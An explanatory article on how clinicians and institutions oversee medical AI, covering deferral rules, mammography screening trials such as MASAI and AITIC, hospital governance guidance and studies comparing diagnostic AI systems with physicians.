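The JAMA paper suggests that medicine could develop as chess did. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) made the same comparison but concluded that physicians should sign off on every treatment.

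The dates complicate the argument. If human-computer teams stayed ahead until anywhere near 2017, then for years humans could still improve the play of computers that reliably beat them. In that case, being better than doctors would not be enough to make a doctor's help harmful, and the AI might have to be much better.

Chess also has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. In medicine, drugs and guidelines change, and a crucial fact may be missing from the record. A reader commenting on Prasad's essay argues that this affects the studies of human-AI teams. Establishing the facts is much of the work in a clinic, but in most of these studies an expert had already assembled and checked the case, so the physician had no false or missing facts to correct.

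A chess game ends in a result that nobody disputes, and a program can learn from millions of games against itself. Chess is a reasonable guide to some medical tasks, such as insulin dosing, where the right dose brings blood sugar into a target range and a meter shows within hours or days whether it has. In a 2023 randomised trial cited in the JAMA paper, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. Chess is a poor guide to treating a slow-growing prostate cancer, because the result may take 15 years to appear, nobody learns what the other treatment would have done, and two patients can disagree about which result is better.

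### Better on average but not for everyone

It matters whether "consistently better" means better on average or better for every group, because a patient whose cancer the AI misses gains nothing from its success with other patients. Chess is different because only a program's total score counts, so it can make up for playing one opening badly by winning other games.

In this example, the doctor again catches half of the AI's mistakes and changes 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The AI now treats 10,000 patients and makes 100 mistakes, 50 among 9,500 typical patients and 50 among 500 patients with an unusual form of the disease.

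| Whose cases the doctor reviews | AI mistakes left | Mistakes the doctor adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody's | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| Only the 500 unusual patients' | 75 | about 5 | about 80 |

Having a doctor review every patient makes care worse, as the JAMA paper predicts. But removing the doctor entirely leaves about 20 mistakes that she could have prevented by reviewing one patient in twenty. The paper's reasoning supports keeping her for those patients. The paper exempts radiology because AI has not reliably outperformed physicians there, and the same exemption should apply to any group of patients for whom that is true.

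Applying it requires data that even a good trial may lack. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on the retinopathy test's sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people with full results were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had retinopathy, far too few to show whether the test works as well for Asian patients. Full results were also missing for about 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants, either because the AI could not read their photographs or because the Wisconsin centre had not completed a grading.

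## The case for dividing patients and tasks between AI and clinicians

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose that AI and radiologists do separate parts of the work, which they call role separation. They criticize the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist sees the AI's opinion while reading an image. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", so they ignore some good advice and accept some bad. Topol adds that several recent studies found no benefit from combining physicians with AI, though he thinks it is too early for a definitive conclusion. Both reject complete automation on current evidence.

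They describe three ways to divide the work. In an AI-first workflow, the AI does the first part of the job, such as extracting relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In a clinician-first workflow, the radiologist reads the image, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In case allocation, some patients are handled by AI alone, some by radiologists alone, and the rest by both together. A hospital could use more than one of these approaches. Rajpurkar imagines a trauma centre that uses the AI-first workflow for chest X-rays overnight and switches to clinician-first when teaching junior doctors.

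Case allocation is the most controversial, because some patients' images never reach a radiologist. It needs a rule for deciding which patients those are.

### When the AI should pass on a case

The rule compares expected losses. An expected loss is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up. For a case x, let A(x) be the expected loss if the AI decides, C(x) the expected loss if the clinician decides, and t the cost of the clinician's time. The AI should defer when

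C(x) + t < A(x)

The surgeon who thinks a missed ovarian cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation could count the operation as one unit of harm and the missed cancer as nine. If an AI estimates a woman's risk of cancer at 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, from clearing her and 0.95 from operating, so the AI would clear her. A specialist examining the same women might miss 20% of cancers and operate on 10% of benign tumours. The expected harm from deferring to the specialist for this patient would then be 0.05 × 0.2 × 9 plus 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.19. Deferring would prevent about 0.26 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if the specialist's time is worth less than that.

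At a 1% risk, the AI's expected loss is 0.09 and the specialist's is about 0.12, so the AI should keep the case even before counting her time. At a 60% risk, the AI would operate and again do better than she would. With these figures, the specialist is the better judge only when the risk is between about 1% and 33%. If her time counts as a loss of 0.1 units per patient, the range narrows to about 3% to 30%.

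The calculation requires a calibrated AI, because one that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 5% will keep patients it should refer to a clinician. It also requires an estimate of how well the clinician would do on that kind of case, and hospitals rarely have one.

The rule can apply to whole groups as well as to single patients. If the earlier hypothetical hospital sent group B, where the AI did worse, to clinicians, sensitivity would be 91.0%, higher than the AI or clinicians achieve alone. Clinicians would see only a tenth of the patients.

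Whether that is worth their time depends on how common the disease is. If one patient in five has it, clinicians find one extra case for about every 42 group B patients they see. If it is as rare as breast cancer is among people screened for it, they find one extra case for about every 1,400.

### Teaching a system to defer

The simplest deferral system sends clinicians the cases where the AI's predictions are least certain. Health Imaging describes an early example for mammograms from the Berlin company Vara, which researchers tested on nearly 1.2 million past examinations. But deferring a case doesn't help if the clinician is equally uncertain about it.

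In 2018, Madras and colleagues described a method called learning to defer, which trains the AI together with its rule for deferring to a human, using cases that include the human's own decisions. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated deferring as one more answer the model could give, with a training penalty that depended on whether the expert got that case right. A model trained this way can be poor at cases that clinicians handle well, because it can pass them on, so training can focus on the others. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, added deferral to diagnostic software that a hospital already had. It used past cases to find the ranges of the AI's confidence score in which the AI was more reliable than the clinician, and those in which it was less reliable.

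*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Peng and colleagues about combining human and AI judgements. The proof shows that a combination that reliably beats both generally requires data on how their judgements relate to each other, as well as how accurate each is overall.

Amin and colleagues' model gives a reason to have either the doctor or the AI decide alone. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises her estimate to 80%. An AI given the same test result also estimates 80%. If she treats its estimate as new evidence, she will raise hers to 94%, even though the AI's estimate adds no new information. In the model, when doctor and AI rely mostly on the same information, this double counting does so much damage that showing her the AI's advice is never the best option.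 It is better to leave the decision to the doctor while the AI is weak and hand it to the AI once it is strong.

When the doctor and the AI have different information, the AI's advice helps the doctor at first, and the AI does better alone only after it has improved considerably. This assumes that doctors don't get better at using the AI. The model is mathematical and doesn't measure real doctors' performance, but it suggests that role separation works better for a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image than for a family doctor who knows things the AI does not.

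### MASAI: one radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI was used to select which mammograms needed a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for women screened at four sites in 2021 and 2022.

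Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. Examinations scoring 10 made up 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or above, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which she was supposed to do after reading the image herself. Radiologists in the trial were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Examinations that the software failed to process went through standard reading.

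The table combines these results with the later follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
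| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. For this reason, the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test the researchers had set in advance, which required the whole range to stay below a 20% increase. The result is good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse than standard screening, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

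Invasive lobular cancers were an exception, with radiologists finding 31 with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to appear between screenings. A programme that adopts this system should therefore count them separately.

MASAI also mixes case allocation with assistance. The researchers showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias" that would make them more suspicious of high-scoring images and less suspicious of low-scoring ones. The trial cannot separate the effect of showing the scores from the effect of assigning one reader or two. The radiologists also rejected most of the AI's alarms, recalling only 39% of the women even in the top 1% of risk, so the results do not support letting this software recall women by itself.

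The trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine in one part of Sweden. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* cautions that the benefits depend on the tool and how a programme uses it. Researchers in Norway, Australia and the UK are running further randomised trials, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

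### Mammograms with no human reader

A Spanish trial called AITIC, published in March 2026, tested removing the one radiologist who read low-risk mammograms in MASAI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* describes the design. Elías-Cabot and colleagues used the same version of Transpara as MASAI to screen 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the AI strategy, examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had the standard reading by two radiologists, so no woman relied on the software alone.

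The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread and still found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also raised the share of women recalled from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this increase was within the trial's limit. But OncoDaily reports that the limit was a 5% relative increase, which the strategy exceeded with a relative increase of nearly 15%.

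Standard reading found 11 cancers among the examinations that the AI strategy left unread. Having two radiologists read all of those examinations would take about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with about 316 for standard reading as a whole. A screening programme short of radiologists might reasonably use their time elsewhere, although the 11 women with those cancers would be worse off.

Dividing the work more finely might prevent most of these misses. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram. Based on the published figures, the software wrongly cleared about one in 1,000 low-scoring tomosynthesis examinations and about one in 5,000 low-scoring ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest keeping a radiologist for tomosynthesis even if the software clears ordinary mammograms alone. The true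 number of missed cancers may be higher, because these results would not include cancers that both strategies missed.

### An AI takes the history and a doctor decides later

A consultation can also be divided. In the version of AMIE with guardrails, one part of the system interviews the patient by text, and another checks every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites the reply if it contains any. The AI then writes a note with the patient's account, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits these, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. The main practical advantage is that the physician does not have to be available while the patient is typing.

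*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports results from 60 simulated cases. Raters judged that the AI avoided individual advice in 90% of consultations, compared with 92% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for primary care doctors. The AI covered 64% of the warning symptoms the case writers had listed, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. After the supervising physician's review, an automated grader found the correct diagnosis listed first in 82% of the AI's cases, 63% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 53% of the doctors'. Supervising the AI took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study.

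The AI drafts the diagnosis and the plan, so the physician who is meant to decide is reviewing a draft, and the tasks are less clearly divided than they seem. Physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%.

Physicians were more useful for checking facts. In one case, the AI left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so wrongly treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The researchers found that physicians consistently corrected details the AI had invented. But in interviews, physicians complained that they had too little scope to contact the patient directly. If their main contribution is to get the facts right, the design should give them more scope to do so.

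### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

The company K Health uses deferral in virtual urgent care. Its software questions the patient for about five minutes, reads the medical record and, if it is confident enough, recommends a diagnosis and treatment before the physician joins. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, reviews a study of the system published in the Annals of Internal Medicine. Among 639 visits for common complaints with complete records, the AI withheld its advice in 133, or 21%. The researchers excluded these visits and those not handled by a physician, then compared the AI with physicians in the remaining 461. Expert reviewers rated the AI's decisions optimal or reasonable in 86% of the cases they examined, and the physicians' in 79%.

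Those ratings are open to doubt. The reviewers knew which decisions were the AI's, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. When the AI and the physician had disagreed, the reviewers' first ratings differed widely from one another more than half the time.

Shahriar also objects that the AI was excused from a fifth of the cases, and a reader commenting on his article says that any doctor allowed to skip those would look stellar. This is a good objection to the headline that AI beats doctors, but a weaker one to dividing the work. If the AI decided only the visits it was confident about, physicians would handle the other fifth as they do now. If the ratings are taken at face value, the divided service would be seven points better on about four-fifths of visits and no worse on the rest, a gain of five or six points overall. This gain doesn't depend on how well physicians now do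 on the visits the AI would pass to them, but it assumes they would do as well if those were their only visits.

### Confident mistakes

Deferral fails when the AI is wrong and confident. Suppose an AI would be wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and it defers to clinicians on the 2,000 it is least sure about, which include 400 of those mistakes. That is a good deferral rule, but the other 100 patients get a wrong answer that no clinician reviews. If the AI was trained on few patients from some group, most of the 100 could come from that group, because a model can be as confident about unfamiliar cases as about familiar ones.

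A clinician who reviewed all 10,000 cases might catch some of these mistakes, but she would have five times as many cases to look at.

A hospital that randomly checked a tenth of the cases the AI kept would review 800 and find about ten of the mistakes. That would show roughly how often the AI is confidently wrong, but about 90 patients would still have the wrong answer. Sending a whole group, such as group B, to clinicians protects its patients better, because they would see a clinician even if the AI were 99% sure. But a hospital can do this only for groups where it already knows the AI does badly.

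### Clinicians who see only the hard cases

Dividing patients also changes the clinicians' work. In AITIC, radiologists found a cancer in about one of every 158 examinations under standard reading. Under the AI strategy, they read only the higher-risk examinations and found a cancer in about one in 50. They recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read, compared with about 5% under standard reading.

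Changing which patients clinicians see could make them better or worse. The MASAI researchers hoped that radiologists would miss fewer cancers if they knew they were reading high-risk images. But a radiologist who rarely sees a healthy breast might also become less sure of what normal looks like and recall too many women. Amin and colleagues point out that learning-to-defer methods assume the human's way of deciding doesn't change. The clinicians' 82% sensitivity in group B was measured when they saw all patients, and it might not hold once they see only group B. If it fell below the AI's 70%, the AI would be better there too, and dividing the patients would do harm. A hospital therefore has to measure its clinicians' performance again after it changes their caseload.

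The savings may also be smaller than they appear, because both mammography trials counted readings rather than the time they took. The AI strategy in AITIC cut readings by 64%, but if the remaining readings took twice as long as average, it would cut radiologists' time by only 27%.

Rajpurkar's clinician-first workflow for teaching would leave trainees some ordinary cases to learn from, but a hospital would have to pay radiologists to read images that the AI could have cleared.

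## The case for oversight by institutions instead of individual clinicians

A hospital can send a group of patients to clinicians only after somebody notices that the AI does badly with that group. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that the clinicians using the AI will notice. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) describes three levels of governance. Regulators and accreditors can check a product for the whole country, a hospital can check it in its own wards, and a clinician can check each output. Price argues that too much of the work now falls to the clinician, who is poorly prepared for it.

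Price told Michigan Law that clinicians often fail to catch AI errors because double-checking takes time they don't have, and because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Often there is no suitable clinician to do the checking. For example, a town without an ophthalmologist has little use for a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs one to confirm every answer.

### A rate that one clinician cannot see

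Even a clinician with plenty of time would struggle to notice an error that mainly affects one subgroup. Suppose an AI misses 20% of cases of a disease in one group of patients and 10% in everyone else. A clinician who sees ten cases from that group each year should expect two misses, compared with one if the AI worked as well for that group as for everyone else.

She has almost no chance of telling these apart. Even if the AI had no problem with the group, she would see two or more misses by chance in about one year in four. If it did have the problem, she would still see one miss or none in more than a third of years. She would need about eight years of such patients to have a good chance of recognising the higher rate, and the developer would probably have changed the software by then. She would also have to learn about every miss, but a patient whom the AI wrongly clears may later go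 to a different doctor.

If several hospitals pooled the records of 50 such clinicians, they would find about 100 misses among 500 patients instead of the expected 50. Chance would almost never produce that gap. Paying closer attention would not help a single clinician notice the problem, because each miss looks like the occasional mistake that any test makes.

This argument leaves some room for individual review. A clinician who can see a tumour on a scan can correct the AI's reading of that scan without knowing its error rates. But she cannot learn from her own patients that she should trust the AI less with a particular group of patients. Knowing this matters most in cases so hard that she would otherwise accept the AI's answer.

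Reports of individual mistakes have a similar gap. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, points out that the FDA's database of device problems collects recognised failures, such as injuries or malfunctions, but does not measure overall performance. He cites a study in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues add in a 2026 Lancet essay that a single reviewer can overlook harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. An AI could do well enough for women and for older patients but badly for older women. They call human review "symbolic reassurance" in their summary, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces in *Who's really in the loop?*. Hospitals, too, find smaller groups harder to monitor because they have fewer such patients.

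### How required review can protect a bad system

Some critics think requiring human review can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, many about courts, policing and welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

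Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe. Officials who would never let a poor algorithm decide alone may accept it if a person has to approve its output. If that person rarely catches the errors, the public suffers much the same harm, and there is less pressure to fix the algorithm. Green says officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only when people frequently override it.

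Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. A tool can therefore face less scrutiny because a doctor will review its output, even if nobody has shown that doctors catch its mistakes.

Much of Green's evidence comes from judges, police officers and laypeople, so it cannot establish how well doctors review AI. But his point about false reassurance applies wherever officials count review as a safeguard without testing whether it works.

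Green would require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that people can oversee it, and then to win public approval. He would keep people involved in some decisions, but would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly alone if the decision needs little human discretion. Price also accepts some autonomy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants developers to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and he wants experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Institutional oversight is therefore compatible with autonomous AI if an institution has tested the system and keeps checking it.

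### What a clinician needs in order to oversee an AI

Toro-Tobon's BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overruling it means reassuring the patient, documenting her reasons for skipping a biopsy, and risking liability if the AI was right. She is free to disagree with the AI, but agreeing is less work and less risky for her.

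*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen from Duke Health and Erasmus MC, proposes four conditions for making a clinician's judgement an effective safeguard: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. An endocrinologist reviewing an AI's cancer flag, for example, needs to know how often the AI mistakes cysts for cancer. She also needs a few minutes to look again, her hospital's backing if she decides against a biopsy, and a way to stop the flag from triggering one automatically.

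She cannot arrange most of this herself. The commentary's framework covers everything from procurement to decommissioning. The table below sketches what the four conditions could require of a hospital using this thyroid software.

| | Purchase | Launch | Operation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Get error rates for each patient group | Test on local scans and show clinicians where the AI fails | Tell clinicians about updates and new error patterns | Find patients whose past results may be wrong |
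| Time | Include checking time in the cost | Lengthen appointments | Reduce caseloads if clinicians approve flags without looking | Allow for slower work without the AI |
| Authority | Refuse contract terms that discourage overrides | State in writing that clinicians may overrule the AI | Check that nobody suffers for overruling it | Let the hospital stop using it without the developer's consent |
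| Ability to intervene | Insist on an off switch | Rehearse a clinic without the AI | Keep clinicians in practice at reading scans alone | Have another service ready to take over |

Time may be the most expensive condition to meet. If checking takes three minutes per patient and an endocrinologist sees 20 patients a day, she needs an extra hour a day, which could cancel the savings that justified buying the software. Knowledge can be hard to get however much the hospital spends. Price cites a study of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, in which fewer than a third had results reported by sex and fewer than a quarter by age.

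The knowledge condition also makes pooled figures useful to the clinician with ten patients a year. She cannot discover on her own that the AI misses twice as many cases in one group, but if the hospital tells her, she can order another test for patients in that group.

### What hospitals have to set up

In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI announced guidance it had written with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals (CHAI, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that each hospital name at least one person with technical expertise to lead its use of AI. Doctors who suspect a problem would then have someone to tell. A committee or an existing team would choose and oversee AI tools, write the rules for using them, and help keep the hospital's board informed about results and harm.

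Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask how the developer tested it and checked it for bias, and whether the developer will validate it on patients like the hospital's own. Local approval is especially important for the risk scores used in emergency departments. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop these scores themselves and that the scores are often unregulated, so there may have been no outside check. Once a tool is in use, the hospital should monitor its performance, checking tools that guide clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork.

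The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to record AI errors, including near misses and biased outputs, as they record other safety problems. Hospitals would then send reports that identify neither the hospital nor its patients to an independent organisation, which could look for patterns across hospitals.

The guidance is weaker on the power to suspend a system, which is not among the key requirements in Palmieri and colleagues' summary of all seven parts. A committee that finds a dangerous fault but cannot stop the AI must persuade someone else to act while patients remain at risk. In Europe, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to deactivate it if necessary, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities.

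Patient representation is optional too. The Joint Commission and CHAI say only that the team "could include" people who reflect the needs of patients and caregivers. According to Palmieri and colleagues, hospitals do not have to follow any of the guidance to be accredited. 24x7 reports that the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly.

### Small hospitals lack staff and data

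Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that smaller hospitals can afford this oversight. They cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally, but only 44% had used their own data to check for bias.

Money would not solve the whole problem. A small hospital that treats 30 people a year from the group in the earlier example should expect six misses, compared with three if the AI had no problem with the group. But even without a problem, the hospital would see six or more misses by chance about one year in 14. It is better placed than the lone clinician, but it could still take years to be confident.

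Palmieri and colleagues reply that a national body could do much of the testing once, so that each hospital doesn't have to repeat it. Hospitals hiring doctors rely on state licensing boards instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of private laboratories to do the testing. The Trump administration opposes that approach, and critics worry that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant companies.

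National testing also cannot show that an AI works everywhere. The Regulatory Review describes Price's example of pneumonia software that did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. Small hospitals could better judge whether an AI works for them by pooling their results. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) suggests that these hospitals share regional resources and use existing advisory bodies.

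A hospital with no such help may rely on its clinicians, who are no better than clinicians elsewhere at judging how often the AI makes errors. It could also decline to use the AI, but its patients might then wait months for a specialist.

### Committees are far from the patient

A committee that meets once a month cannot stop a wrong diagnosis on the day it is made. It also won't know facts missing from the record, such as why Tomás, the man with prostate cancer, might not want radiation. These are good reasons to keep clinicians involved, but they don't make clinicians good at finding patterns across thousands of patients. Price proposes specifying exactly what the clinician is there to do, since explaining a result kindly is a different job from checking whether it is right.

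The committee also needs clinicians to tell it what is happening. Price cites a study of AI problems reported to the FDA, which found that problems with how people used the system were four times as likely to harm patients as other problems. A committee that looked only at the software's accuracy would miss the problems with use. Liu and Liu suggest that repeated overrides should prompt a review. Overrides can then help other patients, because a cluster of them shows the hospital where to look, even if some of the clinicians were wrong to override.

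A hospital may also be reluctant to admit that an expensive purchase has failed. Liu and Liu therefore want a named person outside the team that deployed the AI to be able to trigger a review. They acknowledge that their proposals still need evaluation. Green would assume human oversight does not work until someone shows it does, and it seems fair to hold committees to the same standard.

### Approval by a hospital is not consent by the public

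Liu and Liu argue that an AI can be safe, effective and legal and still lack public authorisation. They are concerned about choices that nobody clearly takes responsibility for, such as how a system that sorts referrals defines "urgent". The risk threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, could be another such choice if a hospital sets one figure for everybody.

Individual consent is not enough, because a patient can refuse an AI tool in her own appointment and still wait in a queue sorted by AI. Liu and Liu want hospitals to disclose where they use AI and to hear from affected people before setting the terms of use. For high-impact systems that patients cannot easily avoid, they would let patient representatives demand reconsideration or pause the system. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly propose community-owned bodies that could suspend harmful systems.

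Hospitals already make many value judgements without asking the public, including which services to offer, so one can fairly ask why AI should be different. Liu and Liu answer that the public should be more involved when a system affects more people, has more serious effects, is harder to reverse, or leaves patients less choice. By that standard, the public should also be more involved in some ordinary hospital policies, while some uses of AI would need very little public involvement.

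Public involvement does not guarantee fairness to a small group. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, the AI did worse than clinicians for group B, which makes up only a tenth of the patients and would probably lose a vote. Liu and Liu say that majority support cannot override protections against discrimination, and that a hospital should modify, restrict or suspend a system if concerns about fundamental interests remain unresolved. The hospital in this example could use the AI only for group A.

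## How well AI and clinicians perform when compared

All four views of oversight depend on how an AI's decisions compare with those of the clinician who might check it, share the work or give way to it. The evidence for breast screening is fairly direct, because trials such as MASAI counted cancers in women who came for a mammogram. Language models do broader work, and most comparisons of them with doctors use old records or simulated patients. AI outperformed doctors in several of these comparisons published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026, though the size of its lead depends a good deal on how the researchers designed the test.

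### Second opinions in the emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published their comparison in *Science* in April. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI language model designed to work through a problem in steps. One experiment used 76 patients picked at random from Beth Israel's emergency department. Narang (2026) explains in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the AI and the physicians each gave a second opinion at three points: when the patient arrived, when a doctor first saw the patient, and when the patient moved to a ward or intensive care. Two doctors scored the opinions without knowing which came from the AI.

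The AI's lead was largest when patients arrived, because their records contained the least information then. At that stage, it gave the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, for 67% of patients, while two experienced physicians did so for 50% and 55%, according to The Slop's *AI beats ER doctors diagnosis real world hospital trial*. With 76 patients, the AI led one physician by about 13 patients and the other by about 9, and chance could easily shift each percentage by ten points.

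The Slop also describes a patient with a blood clot who was not getting better. The doctors suspected that the drugs were failing. The AI flagged the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as a possible cause of their inflamed lungs, and this explanation was correct.

This result is more persuasive than one based on written case summaries, because hospital records are untidy and nobody had cleaned these up for a test. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the study's basic claim is that the AI stays accurate with real clinical data. But he says the models are not good at much of the work of gathering information, though they are very good at combining what a physician has gathered, and he does not think they can replace doctors. OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with newer models by the time the paper appeared, so the study may understate what AI can now do with a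 record.

### Deciding what to ask and which tests to order

Doctors usually have to choose questions and tests before they have much information on which to base a diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company described in *Science* in October 2026, also does this. The system starts with a short description of the patient and must ask for everything else. A language model plays several doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another.

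A second AI, called the gatekeeper, uses the case file to answer questions, and another program compares the final diagnosis with the reference diagnosis. If the file has no answer, the gatekeeper can invent a result that fits the case, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı*.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, was right 83.2% of the time on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials but worked alone.

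The physicians' 36% doesn't estimate how often patients with such diseases get the right diagnosis, because specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison included neither. The physicians worked on only 56 of the journal's cases, which Microsoft had kept apart while developing the system. The 47-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it compares the AI with generalists working alone on cases they don't usually handle.

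The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice but leave out much of it. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, they cover only patients who were admitted to hospital, had an identifiable complaint and ended with a diagnosis. They exclude patients who went straight to intensive care and everyone the department sent home. When clinicians checked 71 of the records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the scoring on the unchecked records is probably wrong too.

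Most of the AI's lead came from the language model rather than Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel, got 78.9% of the journal's cases right and ordered tests costing an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding the panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and lowered the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case. The panel made no notable difference on the emergency cases.

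Microsoft also tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the model scored 72% alone on the journal's cases, seven points below the older GPT-5, and almost 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% with or without the panel. A hospital that updated from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without testing the new model first could have lost accuracy on its hardest cases.

### MIRA and AMIE

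Two papers in *Nature* in 2026 tested AI on treatment as well as diagnosis. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Jakob Kather and colleagues describe MIRA, an AI that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It can choose from more than 85,000 options to order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit patients. Another AI plays the patient and answers only from the history in a real patient's notes.

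MIRA made the right diagnosis in about 87% of more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians, according to NDTV. The researchers compared it with two groups of physicians, one of four board-certified doctors and the other of two board-certified doctors and four residents, who are still in training. With only ten doctors in total, the comparisons are weak evidence about physicians in general.

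MIRA's cases and MAI-DxO's emergency cases come from the same public database, MIMIC-IV, yet physicians scored 78% in one study and 47% in the other, while the AI systems scored 87% and 80%. The two teams selected different patients and gave their physicians different tasks, so neither physician score shows how accurate emergency doctors are in general. The hospital's own doctors supplied most of the reference diagnoses, after days of seeing the patient and the test results.

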